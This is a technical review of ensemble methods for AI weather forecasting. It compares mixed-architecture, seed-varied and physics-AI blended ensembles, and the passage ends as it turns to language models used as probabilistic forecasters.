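|---|---|---|
| Small version of the original | 44.6 | 0.143 |
| Learned numbers no longer tied to latitude and height | 24.3 | 0.143 |
| Position supplied once, before attention | 24.3 | 0.152 |
| Attention in two dimensions | 57.2 | 0.148 |
| Deeper network | 108.9 | 0.143 |

The losses differ by only about 6%, although the largest network has more than four times as many weights as the smallest. Changing the training made a larger difference. When To and colleagues retrained the two-dimensional version with a schedule that shifted the emphasis between wind, temperature and other variables, its loss fell from 0.148 to 0.131.

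The original design was also harder to train. At several batch sizes (the number of examples per training step), it settled on a poor solution, while the two-dimensional version usually did not. All these runs used the same random seed, and To and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to the seed explains some of the irregular results. One run per version is not enough to tell whether a difference of 0.005 comes from the design or from chance. To and colleagues also warn that the original might do much better with carefully tuned settings.

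The British model FastNet is a graph network that transfers weather data from a map grid to a coarser mesh. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of connecting the grid to the mesh. Either each grid point feeds its two nearest mesh points, or each mesh point collects data from all grid points within a fixed distance. The fixed-distance method lowered RMSE on the 0.25° grid by about 2% at long lead times and 5–10% at short ones, but the nearest-point method worked better on the 1° grid.

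Other evidence suggests that a good forecast does not require a specialised design. *Analyzing and Exploring Training Recipes for Large-Scale Transformer-Based Weather Prediction* reports that a 2024 transformer with minimal changes from a standard image model beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only GraphCast's loss function improved the finest detail it could represent from 1,250 km to 160 km.

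These results concern accuracy, but equally accurate models can make different errors, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found with image classifiers. Similarly, Daub and colleagues note that FastNet's connections between grid and mesh may affect local patterns more than global RMSE suggests. The ablations would be directly relevant to ensembles if the researchers also measured how strongly the versions' errors are correlated.

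### The missing comparison with new seeds

The ten-model comparison includes no seed ensemble, so it cannot show how much diversity different architectures add beyond retraining one model with different seeds. A ratio of 0.62 means that averaging reduces RMSE by 21%. That would be a large improvement over ten seeds of one model if their ratio were 0.90, which corresponds to a 5% reduction, but a small one if their ratio were 0.65, which corresponds to 19%.

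The difference between combining several architectures and varying a single design may not be large. Weyn and colleagues' 32 versions of one design had spread–skill ratios of about 0.80 after one week and almost 0.95 after two, close to the ten models' 0.87 and 0.92. The comparison is rough because the 32 older networks were much less accurate, so they could have more errors that they didn't share. The variables, dates and grids also differed.

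The 29 networks that Mahesh and colleagues trained could provide a better baseline. They are the same type of Fourier network as SFNO, one of the ten models. Researchers could start them from the same 30 ERA5 states and calculate the ratio for groups of equal size. The fairest comparison would leave out the three random models and the two unstable ones, and compare the remaining five (AIFS, GraphCast, SFNO, Aurora and Pangu-Weather) with groups of five seeds. In groups of five, unrelated errors would give a ratio of 0.2, instead of the 0.1 expected for ten.

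Even this would measure the combined effect of differences in architecture, size, data and training. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train several designs on the same data with the same loss, using several seeds for each, and compare the error correlations within and between designs. Zaidi and colleagues did something close to this with small image classifiers, but a global weather model takes far more computation to train. To and colleagues put the training of each of the full Pangu-Weather's four networks at about 73,000 processor-hours.

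## Forecast ensembles built from different architectures

Garg and colleagues found that AI weather models of different designs share many of their errors but not all, so averaging several should improve on a typical one. Researchers have combined different designs to forecast weather, solar activity and share returns. The weather researchers compared their mixtures with single models, plain averages or physics-based forecasts, but never with the same number of retrained copies of one network. Some of the work outside weather comes closer to that comparison.

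### Five networks for four-week forecasts

In *An Ensemble of Data-Driven Weather Prediction Models for Operational Sub-Seasonal Forecasting*, Weyn, Kumar and colleagues (2024) combined five networks of three designs. Weyn also led the 2021 study that built 32 models from one convolutional design.

| Network | Weights (millions) | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with a memory | 15 | Design adapted from a short-range rain forecaster |
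| FourCastNet | 46 | Transformer that mixes information with Fourier operations |
| Graph network, NVIDIA's version of GraphCast | 20 | Skipped one stage of fine-tuning |
| Graph network, the group's own version | 20 | Slightly different optimiser settings |
| Graph network, the group's own version | 20 | Also receives sunlight and sea temperature for the times it forecasts |

All five networks were trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2014 on a 1° grid, with squared error as the loss, and then on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2017–2022. During a forecast, they use sea temperatures from ECMWF's physics-based model, ocean information that the 2021 ensemble lacked. Each network runs from 20 of ECMWF's 100 perturbed starting states, giving 100 members.

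Three of the five networks are graph networks with similar designs, so the ensemble is less mixed than five separate designs would be. Two randomly chosen members come from networks with different designs 57% of the time, from two different graph networks 24% of the time, and from the same network 19% of the time.

The test covered 52 start dates from July to December 2023. For near-ground temperature, the CRPS was 17% lower than that of ECMWF's raw 100-member ensemble in week 1 and 4% lower in week 4. But ECMWF normally corrects its long forecasts for bias. It reruns its model for the same time of year in each of the previous 20 years, averages the errors at each lead time, and subtracts that average from the new forecast. With this correction, ECMWF's ensemble was about 3% better in week 4.

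Weyn and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to their own ensemble, but it helped less. They suggest that the networks had less bias to remove, or that their errors on past years, which overlap with the training data, differed from their errors on new forecasts. Either way, part of the ensemble's lead over the raw ECMWF forecasts came from ECMWF's constant errors, not from mixing architectures. For rainfall, the AI ensemble scored 12–25% worse than ECMWF. Weyn and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra model that derives rain from the networks' other output. Averaging over five weather networks cannot remove an error in that later step.

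Weyn and colleagues also ran 100 forecasts with the best graph network alone, changing only the starting states. The five-network ensemble had substantially more spread, especially at short lead times, with a spread–skill ratio of about 0.9. Mahesh and colleagues found a similar increase when they replaced one network with 29 trained from different seeds, so the extra spread may have come from having five trained networks instead of one, whatever their designs. Weyn and colleagues did not test a seed ensemble of equal size, which would have used five retrained copies of the best graph network, each run from 20 starting states.

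Some of the extra spread could also come from constant offsets between the networks. ECMWF's method averages the error over all members, and correcting every forecast by that average would shift them all equally and leave the offsets in place. Comparing the CRPS of the two AI ensembles would be more informative, but Weyn and colleagues compare only their spread.

### What learned weights add to an average

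A plain average treats every model alike. Chakraborty, Maulik and colleagues (2025), in *MoWE*, instead trained a small transformer, called a gating network, to decide how much to trust each of three weather models. MoWE stands for "mixture of weather experts". At each grid point and for each variable, it calculates

forecast = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + b

where E₁ to E₃ are the three models' forecasts, the weights w₁ to w₃ add up to 1, and b is a correction for errors that the models share. The gating network sets the weights and the correction after looking at all three forecasts and the lead time.

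The three models are Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet 3, which contributes a single random forecast. They differ in architecture, training loss and training recipe. The gating network was trained on their two-day forecasts for 1980–2014 and tested on 2015.

At a two-day lead time, MoWE's RMSE was up to 10% lower than that of the best single model. MoWE also beat the plain average for every variable and lead time tested, but Chakraborty and colleagues plot that margin without giving a percentage. The plain average was worse than the best single model at first and became better after one to two days.

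A hypothetical example shows why both results depend on how similar the models are in accuracy. The two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 in every row, and only the second model's accuracy changes.

| RMSE of the two models | RMSE of plain average | Best fixed weights | RMSE with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.87 | 50% and 50% | 0.87 |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.95 | 68% and 32% | 0.93 |
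| 1.0 and 1.5 | 1.09 | 86% and 14% | 0.98 |

When the models are equally good, fixed weights don't improve on a plain average, and the whole gain comes from errors that cancel. When one model is much worse, the plain average is less accurate than the better model alone. Good weights prevent this but improve little on the better model. MoWE's weights follow this pattern. At six hours the gating network gave heavy weight to Aurora, the most accurate of the three models, and by 24 to 48 hours it spread the weight more evenly.

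Weights that vary by location can outperform the fixed weights in the table, because one model may be better over land and another over sea. MoWE's weight maps show coastlines and continents. But the cancellation of errors between models could account for a 10% gain at two days by itself. Garg and colleagues found a day-1 error correlation of 0.51 for 500-hectopascal height. At that correlation, the plain average of three equally accurate models would have an RMSE 18% below that of each model.

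The correction b also adds to the gain, and it doesn't need several models, since a network could learn to correct the errors of just one. The gating network was also trained on squared error, so it could lower its RMSE by smoothing out uncertain detail. To separate these effects, Chakraborty and colleagues could train the same gating network on one model, on three retrained copies of that model, and on the three different models. They didn't test a seed ensemble, although they note that most earlier AI weather ensembles used a single architecture and often varied only the seed.

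The choice of test year adds some doubt, because Pangu-Weather was trained on that year and on the years used to train the gating network. MoWE's weights may work less well on years that Pangu-Weather has not seen. The overlap does not directly favour MoWE over the plain average, since both use the same forecasts.

*Assessing Ensemble Complexity in Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that weights that change with the conditions may add little. The study forecast the output of solar panels up to four hours ahead with 14 predictors, including nine types of neural network. Learned fixed weights did better than equal ones, and cut the error by 1.1%, 4.4% and 1.6% on three datasets compared with a strong single method given the same information. Only the 4.4% gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Letting the weights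 also depend on the weather brought no consistent benefit, and lowered the error by just 0.06% in the study's original 82-predictor system.

Solar output at one site is a much simpler target than a global weather map, so MoWE's flexible weights may still be worth having. Splitting the score into the models' own skill and their diversity, as *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) does for AI and physics-based forecasts, would help to show whether they are.

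### Choosing a model is different from combining models

Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, conclude that the choice of model matters far more to an ensemble than how its starting states are perturbed. They did not mix architectures, so this result does not show that mixing them helps.

The study paired each of three models, FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO, with each of four perturbation methods. Two of the methods add smooth random noise to the starting state, and the other two use bred vectors. Each pairing produced a 50-member ensemble for forecasts of up to ten days in August 2022, so there were 12 ensembles, each using a single model.

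To compare the two influences, Almeida and colleagues divided the variation in each score among the model, the perturbation method and their interaction. They used the same arithmetic as the crossed designs described earlier, but applied it to the 12 ensembles' scores instead of the forecasts.

- For RMSE and CRPS, the model accounted for nearly all the variation, and the perturbation method for less than 10%.
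- For spread on day 1, the perturbation method accounted for 30–50% for most variables. Its share then shrank, and by day 10 the model dominated.
- For the spread of 500-hectopascal height, the interaction was the largest part. Bred vectors depend on the model that produces them, and the breeding starts from this variable.

Suppose that two models and two perturbation methods give these CRPS values:

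| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Model B | 1.20 | 1.22 |

The choice of model accounts for 99% of the variation in scores. This is a reason to use model A, but it doesn't show whether adding model B would help. If B makes the same errors as A, only 20% larger, averaging the two is worse than using A alone. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, the average will probably beat both. The table would look the same in either case. The model share would be zero for two models with identical scores, even though equally accurate models with unrelated errors are the best ones to combine.

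The result also depends on the choice of models and methods. Almeida and colleagues tuned the strength of each perturbation method to give good scores and a suitable spread, which makes the methods perform more alike. They could not tune the models in the same way. For extreme rainfall in Pakistan one day ahead, GraphCast ensembles scored about 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while SFNO ensembles stayed below 0.44 at every lead time. This gap is weak evidence about SFNO's architecture, because SFNO does not forecast rain itself. A separate network, trained on ERA5 rather than on SFNO's forecasts, derives rain from its output.

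Each model also comes from a single training effort. If retraining GraphCast with a new seed would change its CRPS noticeably, some of the variation that Almeida and colleagues attribute to architecture is due to chance. They acknowledge that, with one score for each combination, they also could not separate the interaction from random variation. They left out ensembles of several checkpoints to isolate the effect of the perturbations, and suggest multi-model ensembles as future work.

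For varying the starting states, the study found that the two kinds of smooth noise did as well as bred vectors or slightly better. They also needed almost no extra computation, whereas breeding took three extra model steps for each member. None of the 12 ensembles matched AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's AI model with built-in randomness, in overall probabilistic skill.

### Variants of a weather model and of solar forecasters

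In *From architecture to atmospheric sensitivity*, Bentivegna, Anantharaj and colleagues (2025) outlined an ensemble of 100 architectural variants of Prithvi WxC, a large pretrained weather model, to learn how architectural settings affect forecasts of different variables and of extremes. They say that 100 models are enough to reveal a complex relationship, but their conference abstract contains no scores and no comparison with random-seed ensembles. It therefore shows that a mixed-architecture ensemble of this kind is feasible, but not that it forecasts better.

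Daniell and Mehta (2023) varied both architecture and seed in a much smaller problem in *Probabilistic Solar Proxy Forecasting with Neural Network Ensembles*. They forecast F10.7, the strength of the Sun's radio emission at a wavelength of 10.7 cm, up to six days ahead. Satellite operators use F10.7 to estimate how much the upper atmosphere will slow a satellite.

They used two types of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain stack of fully connected layers, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries information forward from one day of the input to the next. For each type, they built an ensemble in these steps:

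1. Choose six lengths of input history, from 7 to 22 days.
2. For each length, run an automated search and keep the three best designs, which can differ in depth, width and training settings.
3. Train each design ten times from different random starting weights.

This gives 180 networks of each type. Some forecast all six days at once, and others forecast one day at a time and feed the result back in, as in a weather rollout. The table shows the MSE for 2006–2020 as a fraction of the MSE of an operational linear method.

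| Forecast | Networks | Relative MSE |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP | 1 | 0.892 |
| MLP ensemble | 180 | 0.866 |
| One LSTM | 1 | 0.607 |
| LSTM ensemble | 180 | 0.544 |
| MLP and LSTM ensembles, averaged | 360 | 0.558 |
| MLP ensemble, one day at a time | 180 | 0.574 |
| LSTM ensemble averaged with the day-by-day MLP ensemble | 360 | 0.442 |

Adding the ordinary MLP ensemble to the LSTM ensemble made the forecast slightly worse, but adding the day-by-day MLP ensemble cut the LSTM ensemble's MSE by 19%. The second mixture did better mainly because its MLP half was much more accurate. Its halves differed in forecasting method as well as in architecture, but their errors were almost as correlated as those in the first mixture. Assuming no constant bias, we can calculate this correlation from the MSEs of the two forecasts and of their average. It is about 0.60 for the first mixture and 0.58 for the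 second.

Daniell and Mehta suggest that the mixture may have gained from having 360 networks instead of 180. This is unlikely to explain much of the gain, since the error in their own test with MLPs levelled off before 180 networks. A bigger concern is that the gain is unstable. The same mixture had a 39% lower MSE than the LSTM ensemble in 1994–2004, but a 4% higher MSE on a sample from the training years.

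The best mixture's uncertainty estimates were also poor. Its calibration error was 13.4 on the test years, compared with 2.87 for an earlier ensemble of N-BEATS networks, although the N-BEATS forecasts were much less accurate. Daniell and Mehta think that training the N-BEATS members on different loss functions may have improved their spread.

They did not compare seeds and architectures in ensembles of equal size. They could do so without further training because they saved every network's predictions separately. For one type and one length of history, they could compare the average prediction from three seeds of a single design with the average from one seed of each of three designs. Repeating this over many random draws would show the effect of small changes in design, though the designs also differ in training settings.

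### Selecting one model from a mixed pool

*Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (Kale, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2026) reports the benefit of picking a single model from a pool of candidates. The improvement is 38% when three families of network are equally represented in the pool and 23% when there is only one family. This appears to favour mixed architectures, but neither figure measures the performance of an ensemble.

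Because many models can be almost equally accurate, Kale and colleagues keep all the models whose error is close to the best at each lead time. They then estimate how well each would serve a particular decision, such as how to schedule wind power, and select the one with the highest expected payoff. The percentages are the gains in payoff over choosing the model with the lowest RMSE.

The one-family pool contains reservoir computers, which are networks with fixed random internal connections in which only the output layer is trained. Kale and colleagues describe 1,080 versions that differ in size and three other settings. The mixed pool adds convolutional networks and transformers, but Kale and colleagues do not state how many of each they trained or whether the two pools were the same size.

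A larger pool is more likely to contain an exceptionally good model, even if the extra models are no more varied. If the candidates' payoffs are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 about 2.0. So a fair comparison would draw equally large pools from one family and from three.

Kale and colleagues report in a separate table that averaging all the nearly equivalent models improved the payoff by 7–12% in wind, traffic and weather tasks, while selecting one model improved it by 18–34%. They do not compare a mixed average with an average of reservoir computers alone.

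A pool of models that works well for selection may not work well for averaging. The three families were about equally accurate for the first 15 to 20 steps, but the convolutional networks' errors then grew catastrophically. A selection method can exclude those networks at long lead times, whereas a plain average over all three families would include them.

### An equal-size test with share returns

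In *Diversification Across Predictors*, Li (2026) held ensemble size fixed. The ensembles ranked the shares in a Chinese stock index by their next return, and Li scored them by the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns. This correlation is low for every method because daily returns are mostly noise.

| Ensemble of 50 members | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear models only | 0.051 |
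| Decision trees only | 0.054 |
| Neural networks only | 0.055 |
| All three types | 0.060 |

The mixture beat the best single-type ensemble by about 9%. Each member of the neural-network ensemble trains on its own random resample of the data and uses only some of the input variables, which probably makes the members more varied than different seeds alone would. The mixture therefore had to improve on an ensemble that was already fairly diverse. The resampling may also have weakened the individual networks, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found with bagging, and 50 networks with different seeds, each trained on all the data, might have scored higher.

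Li explains the gain by splitting the predictable part of returns into a linear part and a non-linear part. Linear models can't capture the non-linear part, so they all share the error from missing it, even when trained on different resamples of the data. Neural networks can capture it, but they also fit some of the noise. Averaging linear models with networks therefore combines errors that have different causes.

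Mixing architectures reduces the effect of the linear models' shared error on the ensemble but does not eliminate it. Four of the six member types in Li's full design are linear, so in an ensemble of 50, about 46% of pairs consist of two linear models that still miss the same signal. Li derives a minimum shared error for linear models but says only that a similar argument applies to neural networks that fit noise in similar ways.

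In a test on artificial data, Li mixed linear models with two kinds of neural network. The members' errors were less correlated on average than in ensembles built from one kind of model, and the gap between the ensemble's MSE and its members' average MSE was larger. Weak members can also widen that gap, so the result on real returns is stronger evidence.

Li's result may not carry over to AI weather models. A linear model and a neural network differ in which patterns they can represent, whereas graph networks, transformers and Fourier networks can all represent non-linear patterns. Most of them are also trained on the same ERA5 data, so their errors are likely to differ less than those of the models in Li's mixture.

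## Blending AI and physics-based weather ensembles

Weather centres were combining physics-based models in the 1990s, long before AI models could compete with them. Studies of those ensembles explain how adding a weaker model can improve a forecast, and the same reasoning applies when one of the models is a neural network.

In *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005) analysed DEMETER, a European project in which seven models of the atmosphere and ocean each made nine six-month forecasts from four dates a year between 1980 and 2001. For sea temperature in the tropical Pacific, the pool of all 63 forecasts beat the best model for each season and lead time by at most 8%, measured by correlation with observed temperatures. But six of the seven models came first in at least one of the eight combinations of season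 and lead time, and the one that came first most often was 30% behind the pool in its worst case.

Hagedorn and colleagues also compared ensembles of equal size, which studies of mixed AI weather ensembles have not done. They tested 54 members of ECMWF's model against 54 members drawn at random from all seven models, using forecasts of whether summer in the tropics would be warmer than average.

| Source of the 54 members | Reliability | Resolution | Brier skill score |
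|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's model | 0.959 | 0.211 | 0.170 |
| Seven models | 0.994 | 0.227 | 0.222 |

Reliability is high if events with a forecast probability of 40% happen about 40% of the time. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate occasions when an event is likely from those when it is not. The skill score is reliability plus resolution minus 1, so about two thirds of the mixture's advantage came from better reliability.

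Mixing models did not always improve forecasts of tropical rainfall. 18 members from two of the poorer models could score worse than 18 from one of the best. With 27 members, however, every combination of three models beat the single model.

### When a weaker model helps

Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) concluded in *Can multi‐model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?* that a mixture can beat its best model only if the individual ensembles are overconfident. Weigel explains this in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* by dividing each member's forecast into a predictable signal, an error shared by all members of the same model, and random variation. In an overconfident ensemble, the members cluster around the wrong value.

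Suppose that on certain nights the best available information gives frost a 50% chance. Model A is overconfident. Because of its own error, it forecasts 90% on half of these nights and 10% on the others, whether or not frost follows. Model B is even more overconfident and forecasts either 100% or 0%. The table gives the average squared error of the probabilities for each model and for an equal blend.

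| Case | A alone | B alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B err independently | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A and B always err on the same side | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| A is reliable and always forecasts 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

In the first case, A and B err on opposite sides half the time, and their average is then 45% or 55%, close to the correct 50%. Adding B, the weaker model, therefore improves the forecast. If B shares A's errors, or if A has no such error, the blend is worse than A alone.

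Weigel adds that a poor model helps in this way only if its weakness is overconfidence. A seasonal model that cannot reproduce El Niño lacks part of the signal, so adding it to models that can reproduce El Niño would lower the skill of the combined forecast.

Recalibration, which adjusts a model's forecasts using its past errors, can also reduce overconfidence and takes fewer resources than blending. In the example, moving all of A's forecasts to 50% would lower its score to 0.25 without using B. But real signals vary from night to night, and recalibration weakens the signal along with the error, whereas blending models with independent errors keeps the signal. According to Weigel, real models' errors are often so highly correlated that a recalibrated single model does as well as a mixture or better. Several studies got the best results by using both recalibration and blending.

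Weigel and Bowler (2009), in *Comment on ‘Can multi‐model combination really enhance the prediction skill’*, qualified the original paper's conclusion. They argued that combining ensembles that already have the right spread may also improve skill for forecasts days rather than months ahead, because two reliable ensembles can still contain different information.

### Three ensembles for British temperatures

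Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (October 2026) tested blends of physics-based and AI ensembles in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*. They used forecasts of midnight temperature near the ground at 130 UK sites and observations from 112 weather stations. They used data from October 2024 for training and from November 2024 to January 2025 for testing.

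| Ensemble | Developer | Method | Grid spacing of the data | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK | Met Office | Physics-based, UK only | 2 km | 18, from six consecutive hourly runs |
| IFS | ECMWF | Physics-based, global | 0.25° | 50 |
| AIFS-CRPS | ECMWF | Neural network trained on CRPS, global | 0.25° | 50 |

For every whole degree from −10 to 30 °C, the researchers calculated the share of each ensemble's members above that temperature. The blend is a weighted average of these shares. At each lead time, the model with the lower CRPS got a weight of 80% and the other got 20%.

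MOGREPS-UK was more accurate than the two ECMWF models, IFS and AIFS-CRPS, for the first four days, but less accurate than both on day 5. IFS beat AIFS-CRPS throughout. Blending MOGREPS-UK with AIFS-CRPS gave a better forecast than either alone at every lead time. On day 1, the blend beat MOGREPS-UK almost everywhere in the country, even though AIFS-CRPS was clearly the weaker model.

MOGREPS-UK did about equally well when paired with IFS. Both blends beat the blend of IFS and AIFS-CRPS at almost all lead times, even though MOGREPS-UK and IFS are both physics-based models and AIFS-CRPS is a neural network. Combining the two types of model therefore did not by itself make a blend more accurate.

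The blend of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS was about as reliable as the more reliable of the two and had higher resolution than either at all three temperature thresholds tested. In DEMETER, by contrast, most of the gain from combining models came from better reliability. The result for the blend fits Weigel and Bowler's point that mixing models can help at short range even when overconfidence is not the main problem.

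### Component scores and diversity

To find the source of the improvement, Sop Nkuiate and colleagues split the blend's CRPS into the models' own scores and a diversity term. For two models with weights w₁ and w₂,

CRPS of blend = w₁CRPS₁ + w₂CRPS₂ − w₁w₂D

Here D measures how far apart the two forecasts are. It is the integral of [F₁(t) − F₂(t)]² over all temperatures t, where F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the probabilities the two models give that the temperature will be no higher than t.

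This is the squared-error identity applied at every temperature. In the first case of the frost example, the models' average score is 0.455. Their probabilities differ by 0.9 when they err on opposite sides and by 0.1 when they err on the same side, so the average squared difference is 0.41. With equal weights, the blend's score is the models' average score minus a quarter of that difference, 0.455 − 0.1025, or about 0.35.

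The table shows the diversity term two days ahead, divided by the blend's CRPS. The last column follows from it.

| Blend | Diversity term | Reduction from the weighted average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS | About 12% | About 11% |
| MOGREPS-UK and IFS | About 11% | About 10% |
| IFS and AIFS-CRPS | About 9% | About 8% |

The blends differ modestly in diversity. If every blend's models had the same weighted average score, the most diverse blend would have a CRPS only about 3% lower than the least diverse one. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues note that the result depends mostly on the models' own scores, and MOGREPS-UK was the best model for most of the period. The ranking of the blends is therefore weak evidence about diversity, and the diversity terms are more informative.

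Even those terms depend slightly on ensemble size, because random sampling makes small ensembles differ more. If all the ensembles were well calibrated, MOGREPS-UK's small size (18 members) would account for roughly half a percentage point of its advantage in diversity.

### Why the two ECMWF models resemble each other

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues attribute the similarity to the training data. AIFS-CRPS was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF produced by combining past observations with short forecasts from a version of IFS. Where observations are sparse, ERA5 depends more on those forecasts, so a network trained to reproduce it can inherit some of the errors in IFS. The Met Office built MOGREPS-UK on its own Unified Model, which was not used to produce ERA5.

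IFS would be a poor choice of physics-based model to add to Garg and colleagues' comparison of ten AI models, because IFS has already influenced ERA5. A model developed independently of IFS would give a better test.

Besides the training data, shared initial conditions are another possible cause. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, describes the version of AIFS-CRPS that ECMWF now runs every day. ECMWF trained it on 38 years of ERA5 and then on eight years of operational IFS analyses, and its forecasts use the same initial-condition perturbations as the IFS ensemble. If a starting state puts a front in the wrong place, both models begin with that error.

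IFS and AIFS-CRPS also had the same grid in the British test. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues took the temperature at the nearest land point and applied a fixed altitude correction to both, but they derived the correction for MOGREPS-UK from its own 2 km grid. Two coarse forecasts can misrepresent the same hill or coastline in the same way. Three days ahead, IFS and AIFS-CRPS both tended to be too warm, but MOGREPS-UK did not have this consistent bias.

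Evidence from the United States suggests that starting states may be important. *Understanding Similarities and Differences* (2025) compares the physics-based ensemble GEFS with an ensemble based on GraphCast. Both have 31 members and start from the same perturbed states. In one winter and one summer forecast, the two ensembles' errors changed similarly over 16 days, and their maps of spread at an altitude of about 1.5 km correlated at around 0.8.

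GraphCast was first trained on ERA5, which GEFS did not produce, so that training links GraphCast to GEFS less closely than it links AIFS-CRPS to IFS. But NOAA, the American weather agency, also fine-tuned this version of GraphCast on its own analyses, and real weather patterns affect the spread of any good ensemble. The researchers leave open how much of the similarity comes from the shared starting states. Running AIFS-CRPS from Met Office analyses would separate the effects of the starting states and the training data.

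A blend can improve forecasts even when both halves share starting states. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe a NOAA ensemble that pools the 31 members of GEFS with 31 based on GraphCast. For the main weather variables, it consistently had lower CRPS and lower ensemble-mean error than either half. Doubling a well-calibrated ensemble from 31 to 62 members would lower the uncorrected CRPS by about 1.6% even without a second model, so a fair test would also include a 62-member GEFS. The pooled ensemble predicted hurricane tracks better than GEFS did, but hurricane intensity worse.

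### Adding a third model and calibrating the blend

In the British test, the best forecast combined all three models, weighting MOGREPS-UK at 50%, IFS at 30% and AIFS-CRPS at 20%. Its advantage was clearest from day 2 to day 5, and its spread also matched its error most closely.

Part of this improvement may come from the weights. With an 80/20 split, the formula multiplies the difference between two models by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With three models, the multipliers for the three pairs are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, which add up to 0.31. More even weights therefore make disagreement between models count for more, but they also reduce the influence of the best model. Even without a third model, an equal split between MOGREPS-UK and IFS would raise the multiplier to 0.25.

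This distinction matters in practice because the Met Office's operational blend already includes MOGREPS-UK and IFS, as Sop, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Value of including AI weather models within a multi-model probabilistic blend*. One could measure what AIFS-CRPS adds by comparing the best-weighted blend of the two existing models with the best-weighted blend of all three.

For forecasts beyond five days, the researchers replaced MOGREPS-UK with the Met Office's global ensemble, MOGREPS-G. It was less accurate than both ECMWF models, IFS and AIFS-CRPS, but a blend of all three still beat the best individual model up to about day 8. The improvement may have come entirely from combining IFS and AIFS-CRPS, so it does not establish that MOGREPS-G helped. At longer lead times, where MOGREPS-G was unavailable, a blend of the two ECMWF models also beat each of them alone.

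Calibration improved the forecasts further. For each site and lead time, Sop Nkuiate and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a normal distribution that has

mean = a₀ + a₁ × ensemble mean

variance = b₀ + b₁ × ensemble variance

They chose the four coefficients to minimise the CRPS in the training data. Calibration improved MOGREPS-G and AIFS-CRPS by similar amounts, and also improved their equal-weight blend. Calibrating the blend again lowered the CRPS further, mainly at short lead times. This second calibration helps because the average of two calibrated distributions with different centres is generally too wide.

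The comparison between MOGREPS-UK, IFS and AIFS-CRPS used uncalibrated forecasts. Calibrating all three at every site would remove much of the warm bias that the ECMWF models share. The diversity terms would then show whether the day-to-day errors of the ECMWF models are still similar.

The test covers one country and mainly one winter. In July 2025, the blend of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS again beat both models, and the winter results for wind speed were similar. The researchers chose which model got 80% of the blend using scores from the test period, which a forecaster could not have known. This probably had little effect when one model was clearly better, but it could favour the blends slightly around day 5, when the ranking changed. MOGREPS-UK also differs from the ECMWF models in resolution, so its separate origin is not the only source of its extra diversity.

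### Adding a single AI forecast in Australia

Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, fitted their weights more carefully. They used about 16 weeks of temperature, dew point and wind speed forecasts for 569 Australian stations, from April to July 2024. One blend combined ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with its single high-resolution forecast. The other also included AIFS, an earlier version of the neural network that gives one fixed forecast.

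The researchers first corrected each model's bias using the previous 30 days. They then turned the two single forecasts into probabilities by treating temperatures near a threshold as uncertain, and calibrated the probabilities of all three models. They split the data in half, fitted weights to each half and applied each set to the other half. They smoothed the weights across lead times because the best values for individual hours varied erratically.

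Overall, adding AIFS significantly lowered both the squared error and the CRPS. The blend improved even when AIFS was less accurate than one of the physics-based forecasts. For temperature and dew point, AIFS usually had the largest weight early in the forecast, so it was not generally a weak model.

Both physics-based forecasts came from IFS, and blending them gave a CRPS very close to that of the better one. Adding AIFS brought a larger improvement, even though it had learned mainly from ERA5, which is produced with IFS. Its errors therefore still differed enough from those of the IFS forecasts to improve the blend, even though every forecast in it came from ECMWF.

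## Language models as forecasters: repeated samples and different models

Weather models are trained on decades of similar cases. No such record exists for a question like whether Greenland's government will announce an independence referendum date before July, so forecasters increasingly use large language models for such questions. They can ask one model several times or ask several models. Asking a model again takes less computation than retraining it, but produces a different kind of diversity.

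### How a language model gives a probability

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In the simplest set-up, a researcher describes an event in the prompt and asks how likely it is. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, told 15 models to think briefly, without searching the internet, and to finish with a number between 0 and 1.

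Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes a more elaborate system. Research agents collect information about the question and summarise it in a prompt. A language model then sets out scenarios for when the event might happen and gives each one a weight. For example, if the event is 50% likely by the deadline under a scenario weighted 30%, and 10% likely under one weighted 70%, the forecast is 22%.

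A language model that answers the same question twice may sample different tokens, reason differently and give a different forecast. Its weights stay the same, so repeated sampling is like rerunning one trained weather network with new dropout masks or noise, rather than retraining it with a new seed.

### What repeated sampling averages out

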